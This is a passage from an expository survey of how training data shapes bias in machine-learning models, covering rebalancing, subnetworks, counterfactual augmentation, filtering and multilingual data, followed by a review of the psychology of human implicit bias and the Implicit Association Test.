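Balancing the guesses nearly closed the gap, but about a third of the reduction came from worse results for men. The version trained on correct labels had a larger gap but was more accurate for both women and men, so a developer who judged the two versions only by the gap would choose the less accurate one.

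Pseudo-balancing can also backfire. When the new pictures showed only East Asian women, it lowered accuracy on women in the test from 74.6% to 44.1%. A likely reason is that every supposed man in such a pool is a mistake, so equal numbers guarantee that half of the labels are wrong. (With a different rule for selecting confident guesses, balancing the same pool improved the results, so the damage is not inevitable.)

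A task may be harder for one group even when every relevant group has the same number of examples. Raumanns's team also trained networks on three mixes of ages and tested them on equal numbers from five age groups. The youngest patients, aged 50 or under, got the best results with all three mixes, and the oldest generally got the worst. This held even when patients over 80 supplied 35% of the training pictures and the youngest only 5%. The team thinks this is because wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to see on older skin. The mix with the most older patients is a weak test of whether more pictures of older people would help, because it was only about half the size of the others. But the youngest group also got the best results with the balanced mix, which was about twice as large.

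More data can reduce only part of a group's error. Suppose a group's error rate is c + k/√n, where n is its number of examples, k reflects how varied the group is and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If two groups each have 900 examples and a c of 2%, but k is 30% for the first and 60% for the second, their error rates are 3% and 4%. The second group needs 3,600 examples to match the first group's 3%. If the second group's c were 5%, no number of examples of the same kind would bring its error rate down to 3%.

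Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained programs to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Training only on African faces led to smaller differences in accuracy between racial groups than training on a balanced mix. Mixes with extra African faces also gave more equal results. This fits the formula if African faces were harder for these programs to learn. However, a smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean better results for everyone.

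Poor pictures or labels can raise c. Camera makers have often tuned default settings to lighter skin, so photographs of darker faces may contain less detail. Buolamwini and Gebru checked for this by separately analyzing the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included many people of each skin type. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, so differences in picture quality between countries did not explain the result. Labels are harder to check, and adding examples whose labels have the same slant does not help, as with the ratings of job candidates.

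Balancing also works only on attributes that somebody has recorded. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Tianlu Wang, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2019) is a later paper by the team that studied cooking photographs. The researchers selected pictures so that each labelled object or activity appeared equally often with women and with men, and trained a network to predict those labels. They then used a second program to guess the person's gender from the network's predictions alone. It guessed more accurately from the predictions than from the true labels, so the network had added a link with gender. This amplification was about as strong as it was without balancing.

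Unlabelled details are a plausible cause of bias that remains after rebalancing. Suppose equal numbers of women and men appear in the cooking pictures, but children appear more often with women throughout the collection. If children are also more common in cooking pictures than in others, a network can use them as a clue to cooking and will then predict cooking too often for women. Balancing the children as well would require somebody to notice and label them, and there may be many more such details.

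A group can have many examples but few different ones. If ten women are each repeated nine times, a large network can still memorise all ten. Reweighting then stops working too, because the penalty on those examples is close to zero and multiplying it by five barely changes it. Robust training on CelebA failed for a similar reason when it ran to the end.

Whether two examples count as different depends on the task. Gwilliam's team found that adding more photographs of people already in the collection, instead of photographs of new people, could improve accuracy for all racial groups. A program that matches faces has to learn how one person's appearance varies, so a second photograph of the same person gives it information that an exact copy would not.

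### Less biased networks inside biased ones

When a model does badly on a rare group, it may never have learned the features it needs, or it may have learned them but rely more on a shortcut. The first problem calls for more or different training, while the second might be fixable in the finished model.

In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues looked for the second kind of problem. They trained networks in the ordinary way on skewed data, froze all the weights and attached a switch to each neuron or filter (a unit that detects one pattern across a picture). Then they trained only the switches. The neurons and filters left on form a subnetwork, a smaller network whose weights are unchanged.

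One of their data sets contained digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit usually had its own colour. Another contained small photographs in ten classes, each usually paired with one kind of distortion. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures where these pairings no longer held.

| Training data | Share with the usual pairing | Original network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
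| Digits | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% |
| Photographs | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| Photographs | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% |

On CelebA, the method raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 90% while removing about two-thirds of the network. Pruning alone does not explain such gains, because on the digits, switching off filters at random quickly lowered accuracy, and switching off those with the smallest weights never raised it above its original level.

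Finding the subnetworks still involved rebalancing, however. To train the switches, De Moura Matos and colleagues used labels for the shortcut feature and weighted the examples so that every combination of digit and colour counted equally. With ten digits and a 99% skew, each digit on an unusual background counted 891 times as much as one on its usual background. Without these weights, accuracy was only about 92%. The procedure also penalized information about colour in the representation, which made the subnetworks smaller but hardly more accurate.

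In several experiments, the team also used a balanced validation set to pick the best subnetwork. This made little difference for the digits, but in a test on toxic online comments, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4% with the balanced set and only to 67.9% without it.

The digit results suggest that the original network had learned a good deal about shape, but that its representation mixed these useful features with misleading colour features that dominated them. Removing parts of the representation made the useful features easier to use. Much of the bias may therefore have been in how the network used its features, though this is hard to separate from bias in the representation itself. The switches act inside the part of the network that builds the representation and leave the final classifier unchanged, so the subnetwork gives that classifier a different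 representation.

The original network may not have "contained" the better one in any strong sense, because training the switches is a form of learning. A network with 1,000 filters has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, and a search through so many could assemble a shape detector from parts that never worked together as one.

In the BalancedFace experiment, Bahiru's team took a network already trained on ImageNet, froze the layers that turn a face into a vector and trained only the classifier on top. All three versions therefore represented each face the same way, yet they differed greatly in how well they performed on Black women. The versions were tested on different pictures, which may explain part of the difference, but the same representation can evidently support both more and less biased decisions.

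Selecting a subnetwork without changing its weights does not always work. On the photographs with a 99% skew, the subnetworks did worse than the original network until De Moura Matos's team trained the subnetworks' weights further, again counting the rare combinations more heavily, which raised accuracy to 42.4%. Either the frozen network lacked the necessary features or the search failed to find them, and in both cases a developer would have to change the weights.

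## Changing the associations in the data

Representing groups equally often in the training data does not necessarily change which attributes each group appears with. To weaken a skewed association, developers have to make more targeted changes, such as editing sentences or balancing how often each group appears with each attribute.

### Duplicating and swapping

In the toy corpus, "he" was more common than "she", but "nurse" appeared mostly with "she". Suppose one developer evens out the pronouns by duplicating every window containing "she", and another uses counterfactual augmentation, which copies every window containing a pronoun and swaps "she" and "he" in the copy.

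| | Original | "She" windows duplicated | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows with "she" / "he" | 2,000 / 4,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 | 6,000 / 6,000 |
| "Nurse" with "she" / "he" | 60 / 20 | 120 / 20 | 80 / 80 |
| PMI of "nurse" with "she" / "he" | 1.58 / −1 | 1.17 / −1.42 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Gap in PMI | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| "She" as a share of pronouns near "nurse" | 75% | 86% | 50% |

Duplication makes the pronouns equally frequent and lowers both PMI values, but the gap between them stays at 2.58 bits. The gap equals log₂ [P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he)], and "nurse" still appears in 3% of the "she" windows and 0.5% of the "he" windows. A model that predicts the next word would become more skewed, because "she" now makes up 86% of the pronouns near "nurse". Duplication does help with "visitor", which had no skewed association, because its 20 windows with "she" become 40, as many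 as it has with "he".

Augmentation closes the gap by adding, for every window that links nursing with one pronoun, a copy that links it with the other. In real text, developers also swap nouns. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of changing a guy programming at his computer to a woman programming at hers.

### Retraining on altered text

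In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested augmentation by training small language models from scratch on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made the corpus about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. They measured bias by averaging the scores from two tests of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite.

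Augmentation clearly lowered the score, while random duplication lowered it only a little. Both slowed the learning of grammar and general knowledge, so repetition caused the slowdown, not the swaps. With longer training, the augmented model nearly caught up with the original. Using a second language model to rewrite sentences with the race or gender changed at random reduced bias further and slightly improved performance. Such small models cannot handle realistic tasks, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend using them to find promising methods that researchers should then check on larger models.

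In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) altered the training of two larger models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B. They tested whether the models could work out who a pronoun refers to, such as who "she" is when a developer argues with a designer because she dislikes the design. They chose sentence pairs that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. Then they repeated a short stretch of training from an earlier copy of each model, 500 steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model. In documents that mentioned the relevant occupations, they changed every stereotypical pronoun to the opposite gender. The same change to the toy corpus would turn all 60 "she" windows with "nurse" into "he" windows, reversing the association instead of balancing it.

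The accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Nadkarni and colleagues had picked sentences on which the model happened to show bias, so some shrinkage was likely in any rerun. But they compared the altered models with models retrained on the original documents, and ran each version three times. The co-occurrences therefore contributed to the bias, though the team stresses that they were not its only cause.

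Models do not always copy the gender proportions for individual words, either. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems whose training data were mostly masculine for the terms studied. None of the systems closely followed each term's more common gender. Correcting the gender counts for one occupation may therefore fail to correct what a system writes about it.

### Gender without gendered words

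Swapping affects only the words on the developer's list, and an older experiment with word vectors shows how much gender information other words can carry. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two sets of vectors that other researchers had "debiased". One method edited finished vectors so that neutral words no longer leaned towards either "he" or "she". The other changed the training of GloVe to collect gender information in a single entry of each vector, which users could delete. Both methods greatly reduced bias by their inventors' own measures.

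Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original vectors, half male and half female, excluding words like "mother" that have a gender by definition. They used k-means to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations of 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with about 50% by chance. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words then identified the original gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

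"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The methods removed each word's direct link to gender but left most of the links between stereotyped words in place.

These methods changed vectors or the training procedure, so the result does not carry over directly to augmented text. But the same thing could happen in augmented text through second-order co-occurrence. If "nurse" and "receptionist" both often appear near "blouse", which has no obvious male counterpart to swap in, they will still share that neighbour after augmentation adds an opposite-gender counterpart for every pronoun.

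### Balancing pictures and captions

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) balanced data for CLIP, a type of model that learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They measured group counts separately from associations, which they measured as the difference between an attribute's frequency inside a group and outside it. For "nurse" in the toy corpus, counting only windows with a pronoun, this difference is 3% − 0.5% = 2.5 percentage points, both before and after duplication.

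Their algorithm gives each example a weight q that satisfies two conditions as nearly as possible:

- average of q × (s − π) = 0
- average of q × (s − π) × y = 0

Here s is 1 if the example shows a woman and 0 if not, π is the desired share of women, and y is 1 if the example shows a given occupation. The first condition makes the weighted share of women equal to π overall, and the second makes it equal to π within the occupation. The team then sampled examples according to their weights, which kept about 90% of the data.

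They trained more than 150 models, switching some between original and balanced data partway through. A general tendency to favour the label "man" or "woman" for pictures that gave no evidence of gender depended mainly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Associations between gender and occupation instead changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller data set, therefore works well against skewed counts but less well against skewed associations.

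Balancing the data from the start also left a good deal of bias. In a newer type of model, the team showed pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and had the model choose which person had a given job. For the job with the largest skew, the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one collection of faces, or from a split of about 69–31 to 65–35. The balanced model was also slightly better at ordinary image recognition, but balancing had made the earlier models worse at matching pictures with captions, partly because it removed many pictures of people.

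In *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reduced measured bias in language models that had already finished their main training. They used gender-balanced sentences written by a larger model, after filtering out those likely to do harm. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes largely survived post-training in their models, and concluded that developers need to intervene earlier. But that post-training had other aims, so their results do not rule out a targeted correction, though the evidence from CLIP suggests the correction would probably need to be long.

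### What filters remove

Developers usually filter web text to remove abusive, sexual or badly written material. This can weaken a group's association with abuse, but it can also make the group rarer in the data. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention a group and 100 of them are abusive. If a filter removes 50 abusive sentences and 500 harmless ones, 450 sentences remain, 50 of them abusive. The abusive share rises from 10% to about 11%, even though the number of abusive sentences has halved.

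When Trhlik and colleagues deleted every sentence their software classed as toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the corpus, the bias score fell substantially and performance fell slightly. Deleting the same number of other sentences hurt performance as much but reduced bias less. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences also reduced bias less than deleting them, perhaps because the rewritten text contained that model's biases.

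Filters in common use are less precise. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven of them to web pages that mentioned people whose gender and origin they could look up. A list of banned words, mostly sexual, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter that favours pages similar to ones recommended on Reddit removed far more, 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. Their conclusion that filtering affects women most is therefore true of the word list but not of the quality filter. By their figures, women's share of all mentions was 21.5% before filtering, about 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the quality filter.

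The word list has a clearer effect on smaller groups. Among sentences that at least one of four filters flagged in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged material. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure may be lower for ordinary text.

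The effect of filtering on a finished model is hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with a billion weights each that differed only in their training text. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised one stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit made gender scores more neutral on both of their tests but moved race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. They tested one training run per recipe, and scores in their separate comparison of random seeds had a standard deviation of about one point, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

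### Adding languages and places

Developers of image models often keep only pictures with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models on such pictures and another on pictures from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. The English-only models sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for Western ones, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower.

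| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Worldwide data helped poorer homes most, but the difference in accuracy on household objects between the richest and poorest homes was still large, falling from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Models trained first on English captions and later on worldwide data remained behind on the culturally diverse tests. When worldwide data came first, brief training on English captions could restore the models' ImageNet scores.

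Pouget and colleagues point out that recognising more of the world's objects is different from having fewer stereotypes. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five models on one European language each and a sixth on equal parts of all five, using about 52 billion tokens per model. The multilingual model was less biased on translated tests and also more accurate. One possible reason is that stereotypes that differ between languages partly cancel out, but the experiment did not test this. Mixing languages can also spread stereotypes from one language to another, which Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) call "stereotype leakage" in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*.

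### Does balancing falsify the record?

If 75% of the pronouns near "nurse" are "she" because most nurses are women, augmented text misrepresents nursing, as reweighting misrepresented town B's doctors. Training on it also makes a model worse at predicting the original text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) adds that simple swaps ignore the social context of a sentence. It proposes using a large model to write more varied and fitting examples, and reports that training a smaller model on them reduces its bias without harming its language ability.

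One reply is that the original text is often inaccurate anyway, as the shortage of female words near occupations in OLMo 7B's training text suggests. But this justifies correcting the text towards the true share of women in each occupation, not towards 50%.

Whether to change the associations in the data depends on the task. A program that forecasts how many maternity uniforms a hospital needs should have data that reflect the true share of women. A program that translates a sentence about one nurse from a language with genderless pronouns has no evidence about that nurse's gender beyond the average. Balanced data make the translation program less likely to present a guess about gender as a fact.

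Swapping does more serious damage to explicit facts. If a sentence states that a quarter of Japan's doctors are women, swapping would add a false sentence stating that a quarter are men. Developers could avoid this by leaving statistics and sentences about named people unchanged. The model could then learn the true share from sentences that state it, without reproducing that share in the pronouns it generates.

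### Proxies that survive a swap

A proxy attribute, which correlates with group membership, can preserve an association after the group words have become uninformative. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé-ranking program that learns from stereotypical clues to favour men. Suppose an employer's records show that it hired 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. Thirty of the women and none of the men mentioned netball, and the employer hired the same share of the women who mentioned it as of those who didn't.

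The developers add a copy of each résumé with the pronouns swapped, so that "he" and "she" no longer predict anything. But the employer hired six of the 30 netball players, or 20%, and 44 of the other 70 applicants, or 63%. The copies have the same rates, so a model that learns these rates will give the men an average score of 63% and the women 37%. The gap has fallen from 60 points to 26.

Weighting the four combinations of gender and outcome equally works better here, because the hiring rate becomes 50% for netball players and for everyone else. But it fails if the model learns to associate the proxy with gender from other data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that a model might link pilots with men even in balanced data, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere.

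They also tried balancing gender against a list of such proxies, including computers and briefcases. This further reduced the models' general preference for one gender but made the associations with occupations worse than balancing without proxies did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. Proxies also affect language models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with nine models, mentioning concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" guesses about a person's gender from 14.2% to 34.8%, even when the person was not actively engaged with the concept. Johnson regards proxies as a deeper problem that human and machine bias share.

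### Stereotypes in ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that were current in spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt gave a character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and placed them in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The prompts covered 79 attribute values in ten languages, and the models wrote about 650,000 stories. Three language models then recorded the characters' other attributes.

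The team counted two attributes as associated if the link was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2:

lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

The logarithm of lift has the same form as PMI, so the threshold corresponds to one bit. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each association was. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the typical rater considered harmful, alongside about 200 others. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Larger and more capable models did no better. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

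About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Some were specific to a region, such as a link between rural life and illiteracy, while the link between administrative jobs and women appeared in all ten. The number of harmful associations in a language was not clearly related to the amount of training text in it, so adding more text may change which stereotypes a model produces without reducing their number.

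Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the shared associations come from similar training data and post-training, but they could not check this without the companies' training text. British raters may also have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, which would make the counts too low. The stories also do not show which of these companies had tried to balance their data, so they cannot show how many more harmful associations the models would have produced without such efforts.

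## What human implicit bias is and what its measures show

Judging whether a model's learned associations resemble human implicit bias requires knowing what tests such as the IAT detect in people. Most people who take the race IAT respond faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) reports that the average score of 732,881 people who took the test online was 0.86 standard deviations from neutral, while their stated preference for white people averaged only 0.31. The basic result is not disputed, but psychologists and philosophers disagree about what produces the faster responses, and their explanations imply different things about how long the bias lasts, what changes it and how it affects behaviour.

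### Three explanations of one score

On the attitude account, which goes back to Greenwald and the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, the test detects an association stored in a person's memory. They wrote in 1995 that past experience can affect what people do even when they don't remember the experience. Someone who has mostly seen a group portrayed as dangerous would keep the resulting association from one situation to the next. Before 2000, psychologists generally expected such associations to be as hard to change as habits. A common version of the account adds that these associations affect behaviour most when people act without deliberating.

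Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, put more weight on a person's surroundings. They argue that the test measures which ideas come to mind most easily at that moment. In a later reply to critics, they imagine students who pass a Confederate monument on their way to class, which briefly activates anti-Black associations each time. The title refers to the "wisdom of crowds", where the average of many poor guesses is accurate. Similarly, they argue, one person's score is unreliable, but the average for a town or campus reflects the inequalities and stereotypes that people there encounter.

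The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, argues that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs. Thinking of salt can bring pepper to mind, but that association is neither true nor false. The belief that Black men are dangerous is a claim, so it can be false, and it can combine with other beliefs to produce new conclusions. The psychologist Jan De Houwer has defended a similar view, and *Attitudes as propositional representations* (2021) reviews the evidence for it.

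| Account | Same person, tested again | What changes the score | Link with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attitude | Similar score | Repeated new experiences | Strongest for unplanned actions |
| Bias of crowds | Different score, but a stable local average | Different surroundings | Weak for individuals, stronger for places |
| Unconscious belief | Similar score until new evidence arrives | Arguments and information | Depends on what the person infers |

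Implicit bias can also be defined without specifying its cause. De Houwer's *Implicit Bias is Behavior* defines it as behaviour that is influenced automatically, for example quickly or unintentionally, by signs of a person's social group. By this definition, sorting faces faster in one half of an IAT is an instance of implicit bias, just as driving in a simulator is an instance of driving. How well behaviour on the IAT predicts other behaviour depends on how similar the two situations are.

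### Unstable people, stable places

People's IAT scores often change when they retake the test, so a single score is an imprecise measure of a lasting attitude. Greenwald and Lai combined 58 results and found an average correlation of 0.50 between people's first and second scores. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people who score above average the first time will do so again, compared with half by chance.

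Race tests often have lower retest reliability. The 2020 post *defund implicit bias research*, on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, cites correlations of 0.22 to 0.30 between tests taken a few days apart. At a correlation of 0.25, only 58% of people who scored above average would do so again. Questionnaires can be much more reliable. In *A multi-faceted approach to the study of the relationship between self-esteem and the self-prioritization effect*, a self-esteem questionnaire had a retest correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.30 for a self-esteem IAT.

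The IAT is fairly consistent within a single sitting, with an average internal consistency of 0.80. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* takes the difference between this figure and the test-retest reliability of 0.50 as evidence that a single score contains something systematic that does not last until the next test. This could be a passing influence from the surroundings or a mood.

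Some of the consistency in a person's scores may come from how carefully she takes tests, rather than from her attitudes. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, used mathematical models to separate people's associations from their efforts to answer correctly. Across six data sets with 2,036 people, the estimates of effort were adequately stable between sessions, but the estimates of associations were not. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports that a newer analysis of 109,000 sessions on 39 topics also found that scores depended more on conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations.

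Average implicit bias scores for places are far more stable over time than individual scores. In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalysed race IATs taken by 4,842 people on 18 university campuses. The retest correlation was 0.25 for individuals but 0.72 for campus averages. When they randomly reassigned people to campuses, the correlation for campus averages fell to about the individual level, so averaging alone did not explain the higher figure.

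Small differences between campuses are enough to produce this result. Suppose that campuses account for 1% of the variance in scores, lasting differences between students for 24% and passing influences for 75%. The retest correlation for individuals is then 0.25. Averaging over 250 students leaves the campus variance unchanged but divides the other two by 250, to 0.096 and 0.3. The retest correlation for campus averages is therefore (1 + 0.096) / (1 + 0.096 + 0.3), or 0.79. If the campuses didn't differ at all, it would be about 0.25 however many students took the test.

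Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the tests measure it with a lot of error, which averaging removes. To show the problem with the rival reasoning, they averaged scores by day of the week. Bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and these averages had a retest correlation of 0.95. But the day accounted for only 0.01% of the variance in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's earlier score. The high correlation between the averages therefore doesn't show that implicit bias is mainly a property of the day of the week.

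Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, accept these statistics. They say they meant only that differences between places are more reliable than differences between people, not that they are larger. They add that even a tiny weekday effect could matter in a country of hundreds of millions if discrimination followed the same pattern.

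Payne's best evidence that surroundings shape implicit bias is historical. His slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, compare implicit bias today with the share of the population enslaved in 1860. The correlation is 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states, and present-day poverty, segregation and lack of social mobility partly explain it. Nobody alive today remembers slavery, so something in these places must have passed the bias on.

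However, a stable local average could also come from an upbringing that leaves each resident with a lasting attitude. The average shows that places differ, but it doesn't show that people lose a bias when they leave. Following people who move between high-bias and low-bias places would be a better test. Young children's scores look like those of adults, which gives the bias of crowds some further support. This similarity would be odd if bias built up over decades, but not if children and adults were responding to the same surroundings.

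### Weak links with statements and behaviour

Three large meta-analyses have combined the results of many studies to measure how closely IAT scores match what people say and do. Greenwald led the first in 2009, Frederick Oswald the second in 2013 and Benedek Kurdi the third in 2018. Greenwald and Lai report the average correlation from each.

| Meta-analysis | IAT and self-reports | IAT and behaviour |
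|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, 2009 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Oswald, 2013 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Kurdi, 2018 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.27, someone with an above-average score has about a 59% chance of also showing more bias than average in their behaviour. At 0.10, the chance is 53%. Greenwald and Lai warn against concluding that the link has weakened over time, because researchers may have published fewer null results in the early years and later reviews left out topics with strong correlations. Kurdi's team included only behaviour towards stigmatised groups, so its lower figure is more relevant to prejudice.

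The test's unreliability lowers these correlations, but correcting for it changes the picture less than one might hope. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.50, a correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.14, and with a reliability of 0.25 it becomes 0.20. (This assumes that the researchers measured behaviour perfectly. If they didn't, the true figure would be higher.)

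Three of the meta-analyses tested whether the IAT predicts spontaneous behaviour better than behaviour that is easy to control, and none found that it does. This contradicts the common idea that implicit bias mainly affects people who are off their guard. Kurdi's team also found that it made no difference whether people knew the study concerned discrimination. The IAT did predict behaviour better when the behaviour involved a choice between the same two groups as the test, which fits De Houwer's comparison with a driving simulator.

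*Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (Dolan, 2026) describes new research in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which found that indirect tests predict some decisions involving race, but that people's own reports of their attitudes predict them far better. Indirect tests are therefore a poor replacement for asking people directly, though they might still be useful if they added information that people leave out of their answers.

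### Critics and replies

In *Anomalies in Implicit Attitudes Research* (2022), the philosopher Edouard Machery draws a pessimistic conclusion from results like these. He questions whether the tests measure what researchers intend, how consistent the scores are, how well the scores predict behaviour, and whether what the tests measure causes any behaviour at all.

Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead Long Live the IAT*, had already answered the complaint about consistency, arguing that a modest retest correlation is no evidence against attitudes if attitudes naturally vary with context. He notes that Banaji first expected implicit attitudes to resist environmental influence but changed her mind when experiments showed otherwise. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, objects that defenders had long described attitudes as relatively stable. He also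 asks how Project Implicit, the website that hosts the tests, can ethically give visitors feedback on their scores if the scores depend only on the situation at the time.

Schimmack has a point about what the attitude account now predicts. If attitudes may vary freely with context, low retest correlations cannot count against the account, but it becomes hard to distinguish from the bias-of-crowds account. Greenwald and Lai concede that the IAT is not precise enough to diagnose individuals but consider it satisfactory for studying correlations in groups.

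They also offer positive evidence that the test measures associations. If people's associations tend to be consistent, a man who identifies strongly as male and associates men with careers should also associate himself with a career. A meta-analysis of 36 studies confirmed such predictions more strongly with IATs than with questionnaires. Morehouse and Banaji (2024) add evidence from child development, neuroscience and regional differences in outcomes. Payne and colleagues cite studies that link local average bias to racial gaps in health, school discipline and police use of force. But places with high average bias differ from others in many ways, so these correlations don't show that bias causes the gaps.

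Researchers also dispute whether implicit bias is unconscious. In one experiment that Greenwald and Lai describe, participants learned how the IAT works, practised on two unrelated versions and then predicted their results on five tests about social groups. Their predictions were accurate enough to suggest some awareness of their associations, though other explanations remain possible. In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (2022), the psychologists Bertram Gawronski, Alison Ledgerwood and Paul Eastwick therefore argue that implicit bias is different from bias on implicit measures. They reserve "implicit bias" for cases in which people are unaware that someone's group affects how they treat that person.

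Schimmack rejects this definition in Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022). He argues that it would make 30 years of research irrelevant, because researchers had been studying the effects of automatically activated information, whether or not people were conscious of it. The two sides largely agree about the facts, and on either definition, an IAT score alone doesn't show that a person is unaware of their bias.

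### When scores change and behaviour does not

The psychologist Calvin Lai and his colleagues (2016) tested nine brief interventions on 18 campuses. All of them lowered scores on a race IAT taken immediately afterward, but none had a detectable effect after a delay of hours or days. More than 90% of earlier intervention studies had measured changes only within a single session, so they could not have shown whether the effects lasted.

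Many psychologists concluded that attitudes return to their old level. Vuletich and Payne reanalysed the same data and found that the campus averages had returned to their earlier levels but individual scores had not. A student with a high score before the experiment was only slightly more likely than others to have one afterwards. This fits the "bias of crowds" account better than the idea of a stable individual attitude, although a stable attitude measured with a lot of error would produce much the same pattern.

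A few longer interventions have had more lasting effects. Greenwald and Lai describe one study in which participants completed 13 short sessions over six weeks that repeatedly paired the target with other stimuli. Participants' scores were still different two weeks later. In another study, a university randomly assigned white first-year students to Black or white roommates. After one semester, those with Black roommates showed less implicit preference for white people. The attitude account can explain this as the result of a semester of new experiences, while the bias of crowds account can explain it as the result of a change in surroundings. Testing the students again after they moved out might have distinguished the two explanations.

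A lower score would matter most if it led to fairer behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher et al., 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The interventions changed scores, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but had trivial effects on behaviour. The changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour that did occur. Most of the studies used a single short session, so the result is weak evidence about what years of different experience might do.

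Workplace training has had similar results. Greenwald and Lai describe a programme on gender bias that increased university staff's motivation and self-reported efforts to promote equality, but a follow-up found no significant increase in the number of women hired.

### One telling fact

Mandelbaum argues that implicit biases are beliefs, based on how they can be changed. If they were only associations, he argues, there would be just two ways to alter them: presenting the two associated things separately until the link fades, or pairing one of them with something of the opposite value. Telling someone who associates ten o'clock with beer not to think of beer at that hour does not break the association. If implicit biases were only associations, then, arguments should have no direct effect on the results of an implicit test.

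In one of the experiments he cites, participants learned about a stranger from a photograph and a series of either good or bad statements. They then saw a second stranger and were told whether the first person liked or disliked the second. A reaction-time test measured their implicit evaluation of the second person.

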